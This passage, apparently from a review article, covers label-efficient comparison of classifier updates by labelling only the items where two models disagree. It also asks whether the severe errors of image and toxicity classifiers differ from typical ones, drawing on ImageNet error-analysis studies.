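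Detecting such an imbalance is like detecting a biased coin, and takes a number of labels proportional to (*ρ* ÷ *ε*)². An operator who doesn't check where the models disagree uses most labels on uninformative items, and needs a number proportional to *ρ* ÷ *ε*². Checking therefore reduces the labels needed by a factor of about 1 ÷ *ρ*. With 10% disagreement, a one-point tolerance and a 5% error budget, the proven minimum is 53 labels on average with checking and 530 without it. The procedure matches the lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors.

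*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) studies the choice between two models that can abstain. Under its assumptions, about half of a large pool's labels are enough to prove which model is better, but any procedure required to reach certainty ends up reading almost all of them.

### What the experiments found

Balachandran tested the procedure on 715 pairs of original and updated classifiers for text, documents and images, and on 70 pairs of small language models. Every item had a label, so the true difference in accuracy was known. In the main test of 4,290 replayed data streams, the 95% confidence limits excluded the true difference in only one stream. The procedure detected 651 of the 660 cases in which an update lowered accuracy by at least two points, and it raised no false alarms.

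With a one-point tolerance, 56% of the audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. Among those with more than 1% disagreement, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every item. In a separate comparison on 29 pairs, the medians were 70 labels for the procedure, 2,098 for labelling everything and about 1,950 for a form of active testing that wasn't restricted to disagreements. Most of the saving therefore comes from ignoring items on which the models agree.

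The share of updates that need no labels depends on the kind of update. Many updates in the study were minor, such as storing a classifier's numbers less precisely, which rarely changes its answers. Two unrelated filters that disagree on 4% of comments could not pass the first stage with a one-point tolerance.

The disagreement rate sets an upper limit on the harm from an update but doesn't measure the harm itself. Retraining with 10% of the labels corrupted typically changed 0.51% of answers and lowered accuracy by 0.05 points. One way of compressing the classifier changed 15.1% of answers and lowered accuracy by 14.1 points. About a tenth of the disagreement was harmful in the first case, and nearly all of it was in the second.

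The guarantee also assumes that the data source doesn't change. When Balachandran simulated sudden changes, the confidence limits failed to contain the changing target value in 15.6% of streams. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 items reduced the failures to 6.5%, counted per 2,000-item period rather than per stream.

### A difference is not a total

Comparing two filters only on the comments they classify differently doesn't show how many errors either one makes, because it leaves out the errors they share. If Filters A and B shared another 1,000 errors, the difference in harm between them would still be 405.

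Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) had to add assumptions to get absolute figures in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, which compares two versions of a model that checks heart recordings for an irregular rhythm. Experts labelled only the 307 recordings, out of 4,302, on which the versions disagreed. To estimate the new version's specificity, the share of recordings without the irregular rhythm that it correctly clears, the researchers assumed that the old version's specificity was still 72.7%, as in an earlier study. From the disputed recordings, they estimated that the new version's specificity was about 15 percentage points higher, at 87.5%.

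On a separate, fully labelled set of recordings, the new version's specificity was 88.9%, close to the estimate. But the old version's was 81.4%, not the 72.7% that Musgrove and colleagues had assumed. Starting from 81.4%, the same calculation would have given about 96%. The close match may therefore be partly luck, since any error in the assumed baseline carries over to the estimate.

### When errors have unequal costs

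The comparison still works when each comment has its own cost, because two filters that give the same answer on a comment incur the same cost, but it can require many more labels. In the first stage, the operator has to multiply the disagreement rate by the largest possible cost. If the site's tolerance is 0.01 units of cost per comment and the largest cost is 10, the disagreement rate must be below 0.1%, rather than below 1% as it would be if the largest cost were 1. In the second stage, the main term in Balachandran's upper bound on the number of labels grows with the square of the largest cost, so raising that cost from 1 to 10 makes the term 100 times as large.

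The site must also know in advance the highest harm score an error can receive. With ten annotators per comment, Kang and Mussmann's vote-based scores can't exceed 2.40, which keeps the number of labels manageable. A site that scores a missed threat at 100 would need far more labels. It could sample disputed comments that look like threats more often, but Balachandran's experiments counted all errors equally, so they don't show how much this would help.

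### Dividing a budget of 500 labels

Suppose the site can afford to label 500 comments and wants to find Filter A's worst errors as well as estimate their total cost. It ranks the 400 disputed comments by expected harm and reads the top 150. Suppose these contain 40 of Filter A's clear-cut errors and 50 of its borderline ones. The site divides the other 350 labels between all comments and the ones on which both filters agree:

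| Part of the budget | Labels | Expected findings | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random comments from all 10,000 | 200 | 10 errors, 1 of them clear-cut | The error rate, to within about 3 percentage points |
| Top-ranked disputed comments | 150 | 90 errors, 40 of them clear-cut | Which errors to fix first, and that the total cost is at least 450 |
| Random comments from the 9,600 unanimous ones | 150 | About 5 errors, probably none clear-cut | Roughly how many errors the filters share |

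The site can't simply pool the results, because the three parts should contain about 105 errors among 500 comments, which would suggest an error rate of 21% instead of 5%.

Weighting each comment by the inverse of its chance of selection combines the ranked and random parts of the sample into one estimate of total harm. The top 150 disputed comments were certain to be read, so each counts once. The other 250 disputed comments each had a 2% chance of selection, through the random part, so each one selected counts 50 times. The unanimous comments had two chances of selection, about 3.5% in total, so each one selected counts about 28 times. The estimate has a standard error of about 225, compared with 320 for 500 random labels. Neyman allocation would reduce the standard error to 165, but would find only about 17 clear-cut errors instead of 40.

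If the site mainly wants to decide whether to switch to Filter B, it should read all 400 disputed comments to get the exact difference in harm, and use the remaining 100 labels on unanimous ones.

The site would learn little about serious shared errors from any version of this budget. In the three-part plan, it reads about 340 of the 9,600 unanimous comments and has an 83% chance of missing all five clear-cut errors. Finding none would still be compatible with about 85 such errors, which would do 850 in harm, nearly as much as all of Filter A's actual errors combined.

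## Do high-impact errors differ from typical ones?

Whether a site needs a separate remedy for its filter's worst errors depends on how they differ from the rest. For Filter A, which makes 50 clear-cut errors among its 500, this comes down to three questions:

- Do the 50 fall on different kinds of comments from the other 450?
- Do they have different causes?
- If retraining halves the total to 250, do the clear-cut errors also halve, to 25, or do they fall at a different pace?

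High-impact errors can differ from typical ones in their inputs, their causes or how quickly they become less frequent, and a difference in one doesn't imply a difference in the others. Filter A might miss both threats and mild insults because of deliberate misspellings, in which case different inputs would share a cause. Errors with different causes can also become less frequent at the same rate if the developers work on both.

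Most of the evidence comes from photo classification. The studies below mostly measure impact by how clear-cut a mistake is, and none measures the harm it causes.

### An expert review of every mistake

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine et al., 2022) examined every mistake that ViT-3B, a leading image classifier at the time, made on 20,000 ImageNet photos. Experts had already listed all the acceptable classes for each photo, so a classifier got credit for naming any object in it. ViT-3B still made 676 apparent mistakes.

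An earlier panel had already rejected 455 of those answers. The other 221 were new, and a panel of five reviewers checked each one, using a labelling guide, other photos from the same class and image searches. They discussed every photo they disagreed on, then took a majority vote. In one case they recognized a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis, and concluded that a plain yellow car was a taxi, as the classifier had answered.

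The panel then reviewed the remaining mistakes again. In the end, it removed 298 of the 676 (44%) because the answer was right or unclear, or the label was wrong. That left 378 real mistakes.

The reviewers called a mistake major if it would be obviously wrong to a person who understands the class definitions. Answering "jigsaw puzzle" for a photo of dough is a major mistake. A minor mistake is subtler, such as confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog. ViT-3B made 155 major mistakes, about 41% of the total. The panel also sorted all the mistakes into four categories:

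| Category | What happens | Example | Share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The classifier confuses two similar classes | "sundial" for a wall clock | 64.0% |
| Fine-grained, outside the vocabulary | The object has no ImageNet class, and the classifier names a similar one | "hamster" for a chinchilla | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation | The surroundings suggest an object that isn't there | "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and monitor | 13.8% |
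| Non-prototypical | The object is an unusual example of its class | "hamper" for an odd-looking stove | 7.9% |

The paper doesn't break the categories down by severity, but its totals allow a partial answer. Only 82 mistakes were spurious correlations or non-prototypical objects, so at least 73 of the 155 major mistakes were one of the two kinds of fine-grained confusion. Those two kinds also account for most of the minor mistakes. The 82 could still be unusually severe as a group, with more major mistakes than the roughly 34 expected if severity were unrelated to category.

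These categories describe the kind of confusion more than its cause. To look for causes, Vasudevan and colleagues found the ten training photos that the network represented most similarly to a misclassified photo. For example, ViT-3B had labelled a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel, and all ten of the closest training photos showed shovels standing upright outdoors. The researchers found such patterns relatively often among major spurious correlations, but didn't report the same check for minor ones.

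The mistakes were also spread across many pairs of confused classes. Most pairs came up only once or twice, and the most common pairs five times, so a few batches of new training photos would not fix many of the mistakes.

ViT-3B was slightly more accurate than the best human labeller, at 97.8% against 97.4% on 1,000 photos. It correctly classified all four photos that every human labeller got wrong, but misclassified others that every labeller got right. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* also reports consistent differences between people's mistakes and those of classifiers that outperform them. Both results concern errors in general, so they don't show that a classifier's major errors fall on different photos from its minor ones.

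### The 68 photos of ImageNet-M

Vasudevan and colleagues built a small test set, ImageNet-M, from the photos on which ViT-3B made its 155 major mistakes. They ran three other strong classifiers on those photos and kept the 68 on which at least three of the four classifiers made a major mistake. They believe a future classifier could get all 68 right, because the answers are clear and the reviewers tried to list every acceptable one.

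ViT-3B scores zero on ImageNet-M because the set consists of photos it got wrong. The other three classifiers used to select the photos got 9, 19 and 24 right. A version of the CoCa model, which was not used in the selection, did best with 42. Most older networks, from AlexNet (2012) through the ResNets, got between 10 and 25, but they beat ViT-3B here only because of how the photos were selected. All these scores date from 2022, so they don't show how well today's models would do.

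### Grave errors that come from the labels

Some errors look serious only because the label is wrong. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes the class "tiger cat", which officially means a striped domestic cat but includes many photos of tigers. A classifier that correctly answers "tiger" for one of those tiger photos appears to have mistaken a pet for a dangerous animal.

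A dataset can also make errors look like a distinct group. Of the 50 validation photos in the class "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. A classifier that didn't recognize that building would seem to have a serious weakness on planetariums.

Relabelling helps, but teams don't always agree on the labels. In ImageNet's validation set, 57% of the photos had been checked by more than one study. Those studies gave identical labels to only 33% of the set, so they disagreed on roughly a quarter of it.

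For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 31,250 ImageNet photos and tested several kinds of models on the old and new labels. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 90%.

EVA-02's list of errors changed far more than its error rate. Its answers were correct under both sets of labels on only 84.4% of photos, so about 57% of its errors under the old labels were not errors under the new ones, and a similar number of its other answers became errors. For GPT-4o, about 41% of the old errors disappeared. The 57% and 41% figures include photos that fit no ImageNet class, on which the new scoring accepts any answer. A comparison of grave and typical errors under the old labels would have relied largely on photos that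 the new labels don't count as errors.

Annotators also took a second look at photos where they had rejected the original label and GPT-4o's answer differed from their replacement. In about half of these cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

### Whether grave errors fall faster

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues showed people classifiers' answers that had been counted as mistakes and asked whether each was a clear mistake, not a mistake, or undecidable. Clear mistakes became less common as classifiers became more accurate. The study is dated, since its most accurate classifiers still had error rates of around 10%.

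Label noise can make the share of clear mistakes fall as classifiers improve, even if clear mistakes fall at the same rate as other real mistakes. Suppose a test set has 300 wrong labels, and a classifier makes 1,000 real mistakes, 400 of them clear. If it classifies the mislabelled photos correctly, those answers are also counted as mistakes, so it makes 1,300 apparent mistakes, of which 31% are clear. A better classifier that makes half as many real mistakes of each kind has 200 clear mistakes among 800 apparent ones, or 25%.

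Vasudevan and colleagues avoided this problem by removing wrong labels before they compared ViT-3B with a stronger classifier, Greedy Soups. Greedy Soups made 43% fewer major mistakes than ViT-3B (89 versus 155) and 28% fewer minor ones. Major mistakes' share of the total therefore fell by about 5 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of about 13. They found no evidence that stronger models fix major mistakes first, but with so few mistakes to compare, they could easily have missed such a tendency.

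To compare many more models, in 2023 Peychev, Müller and colleagues, in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, replaced the panel with software. It processes the errors in this order:

1. Accept answers that name another object in the photo or an overlapping class.
2. Set aside confusions within 161 hand-made groups of similar classes.
3. Set aside errors where the photo seems to show something outside ImageNet's classes that resembles the answer.
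4. Set aside photos that the 2022 panel had marked as unusual examples of their class.
5. Set aside answers that name something often found alongside the object in the photo, such as "ski" for a ski mask in the mountains.
6. Count whatever is left as severe.

An error counts here as high-impact, or severe, if none of the listed explanations fits it, a measure that partly reflects the distance between classes. Across 962 models, the share of errors that were severe fell as accuracy rose. For man-made objects, it fell about three times as fast once accuracy passed about 93%. Among equally accurate models, those trained on more images tended to make a smaller share of severe errors.

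The software's severity ratings differ from the panel's. The software classified 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes as severe, so at least 93 of the panel's 155 major mistakes are not severe by the software's standard.

The software's results also can't show whether severe errors have different causes, because it uses an error's cause to determine whether the error is severe. It counted 44% of the panel's spurious correlations as severe, compared with 13% of the fine-grained confusions. It recognized only 7 of the panel's 52 spurious correlations as such, but it was much better at recognizing fine-grained confusions, so a smaller share of those was left over to count as severe.

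The share could fall even if every error had the same cause. Suppose a classifier errs whenever random noise exceeds a photo's clarity. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, clear photos have a clarity of 2, and borderline ones have a clarity of 0.5. Out of 1,000 photos of each kind, the classifier gets about 23 clear ones and 309 borderline ones wrong, so 7% of its errors are on clear photos. If training reduces the noise by a third, the errors fall to about 1.3 and 227, and the share on clear photos falls to 0.6%.

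The share of severe errors can also fall when severe and mild errors have separate causes. Suppose a classifier makes 300 severe errors because it was not trained on photos taken at night, and 700 mild errors for other reasons. New training data removes 200 of each. The share of severe errors falls from 30% to 17%, but the remaining 100 severe errors still have a different cause from the mild ones.

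Other measures show different trends. Bertinetto and colleagues measured the severity of errors by distance in a class hierarchy and found that it hardly changed from older networks to newer ones. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception for current multimodal models, accuracy on counting ranged from only 4.6% to 27.5% even as overall accuracy rose. People count objects every day, so some errors that look obvious may be among the slowest to disappear. But *HumanSightBench* highlights counting as one of the six abilities on which models did worst, and it doesn't measure how much the errors matter.

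### Questions that people find easy

Newer tests are designed to find mistakes that would surprise people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a set of 544 questions that Google researchers released in November 2026. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Most people could answer the questions, so the impact of an error here is how clear-cut it is.

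The exam consists of groups of four related questions, each built around an initial question. An initial question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts and reviewers agreed that it was simple and relatable, and that it would be shocking to see a leading model fail it.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and related questions, their average fell to about 86%. They could solve at least one in every group of related questions, which suggests that they made many of their errors on tasks they could often do. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

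The 73% figure doesn't show that shocking errors are visual more often than other errors are. Suppose a model gets 4% of easy image questions and 1% of easy text questions wrong, and 40% of hard image questions and 10% of hard text questions. If there are as many image questions as text questions at each difficulty, 80% of its errors are visual on both the easy and the hard questions. To find a difference, Kelly and colleagues would need to know what share of errors are visual on questions that nobody had selected for shock value.

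*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, doesn't provide that figure because it uses only visual tasks. It attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason, which is more agreement than random lapses would produce.

Models' errors look much more like human errors on a test that wasn't designed to make models fail. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people and models on 160 questions about the most plausible explanation for something. People were right 85% of the time on questions that at least three-quarters of the models got right, and 49% of the time on questions that at least three-quarters got wrong. Similarly, Kang and Mussmann's toxicity filter made most of its errors on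 comments that annotators disagreed about.

### Whether people can foresee the errors

People without special training can predict some grave errors, which suggests that these errors are not entirely alien to human perception. *When will AI misclassify?* (2023) tested this in five experiments with ordinary photos that fool many classifiers, such as a bird whose shadow makes it look like a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella that resembles a broom. Participants could predict which photos a classifier would get wrong. They could also predict the wrong answer, even when the photos appeared in a continuous stream.

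*Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports a similar result for artificial patterns made to fool AlexNet. In one experiment, 200 people saw 48 patterns and chose between the network's answer and its answer to another pattern. This is an easy form of the task, because someone who would never have thought of "pinwheel" may still see that it fits a pattern better than "bagel".

These results suggest that some bizarre mistakes come from resemblances that people can also see. They don't compare grave errors with mild ones, so they can't show whether grave errors are harder to foresee.

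People may also read too much into obvious errors. In the lab experiments of *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people treated an AI system's failures on tasks that humans find easy as strong evidence that it performs badly overall. That inference can be wrong, and it may lead people to stop using a system that would have helped them. For a developer who measures impact by lost trust, an obvious error can therefore matter more than a subtle one that does the same direct harm.

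### One distribution or a separate group

There are two ways to understand the relationship between grave and typical errors. Grave errors may be the extreme end of one distribution, or they may form a group of their own. The two accounts make different predictions:

| | One distribution | A separate group |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The same kinds of items, further along a scale such as difficulty | Some kinds of items that rarely produce mild errors |
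| Causes | The same causes in similar proportions, once difficulty is equal | At least one cause that mild errors rarely have |
| Pace | Predictable from the fall in mild errors | Can stall or drop independently |

ViT-3B's high share of major mistakes doesn't necessarily mean that they form a separate group. If noise were the only cause, a classifier that good should rarely fail on a clear photo. Its results are consistent with this, since it made 155 major mistakes among 20,000 photos, or less than 1%. If most photos are clear, even a very low error rate on them can produce a large share of all the mistakes.

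The overlap between classifiers is harder to explain by noise. Of ViT-3B's 155 major mistakes, 68 (44%) were on photos where at least two of the three other classifiers also made major mistakes. Those classifiers each got at most about 6% of photos wrong. If their errors had been independent, at least two of them would have been wrong on only one or two of the 155 photos. Something about these photos must cause errors in models with quite different training.

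The one-distribution account can accommodate this if the scale measures difficulty for machines rather than for people. The photo of the upright hammer is easy for a person but hard for a network that has seen many upright shovels. The same scale might also account for minor mistakes. To test this, researchers would need to measure a photo's difficulty for machines without using the errors they want to explain, since otherwise any shared error would count as support.

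### How selection can create a difference

Suppose the news site counts every missed threat as severe and every other error as mild. It finds that 80% of the severe errors contain the word "you", compared with 30% of the mild ones. This could mean that the filter has trouble with comments addressed to a person, or only that "you" is common in threats. To tell which, the site has to look at comments the filter got right. If 80% of the threats it caught also contain "you", the word is just common in threats.

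*Robust slice-level stroke classification in non-contrast head CT* examines only the errors about which a brain-scan classifier was most confident, and finds that most involve weak or ambiguous evidence in the scan. Without a comparison to the classifier's less confident errors, which may well involve the same thing, the study can't show whether the two differ. The classifier's confidence in an error also doesn't measure harm to the patient.

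Selecting photos by how much models disagree has similar effects. Photos chosen by the MAD competition, or for the spread in models' confidence as in *Consensus vs. Controversy*, will differ from random photos in whatever makes models disagree, however serious the errors are.

### A matched comparison

A fairer test would compare severe and mild errors that are otherwise as similar as possible. It could work like this:

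1. Draw items at random from the classifier's ordinary work, and have people correct the labels without seeing the classifier's answers.
2. Have raters score the severity of each error on one stated measure, such as harm.
3. Pair each severe error with a mild one by the same classifier, on an item with the same correct class, similar difficulty and similar confidence.
4. Find a similar item that the classifier got right, as a check on what is simply common in such items.
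5. Have other raters, who don't know the severity scores, identify the cause of each error.
6. Compare how often each cause occurs among the severe and mild errors.

For photos, researchers could measure difficulty by viewing time. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare the difficulty of different datasets on a common scale. Matching on viewing time works well if severity means harm, but if severity means how clear-cut an error is, matching would remove much of the difference researchers want to study.

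The severity of a mistake depends on the classifier's answer as well as the photo. For a photo of dough, "jigsaw puzzle" is a major mistake, but "pretzel" might be a minor one. Researchers could therefore compare two classifiers' mistakes on the same photo, where any difference in severity must come from the classifiers.

If severe and mild errors have similar proportions of each cause after matching, that supports the one-distribution account. If, for example, misleading backgrounds are still twice as common among severe errors, those errors have at least partly separate causes. The researchers could then add training photos that correct for the misleading backgrounds and check whether severe errors fall more than mild ones.

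Such a study would need about 130 severe errors and 130 mild ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a cause that accounts for 28% of severe errors and 14% of mild ones. ViT-3B's 155 major mistakes would be just enough if nearly all had a match. Greedy Soups made only 89 on the same photos, so studying it would require about 30,000 photos with carefully checked labels.
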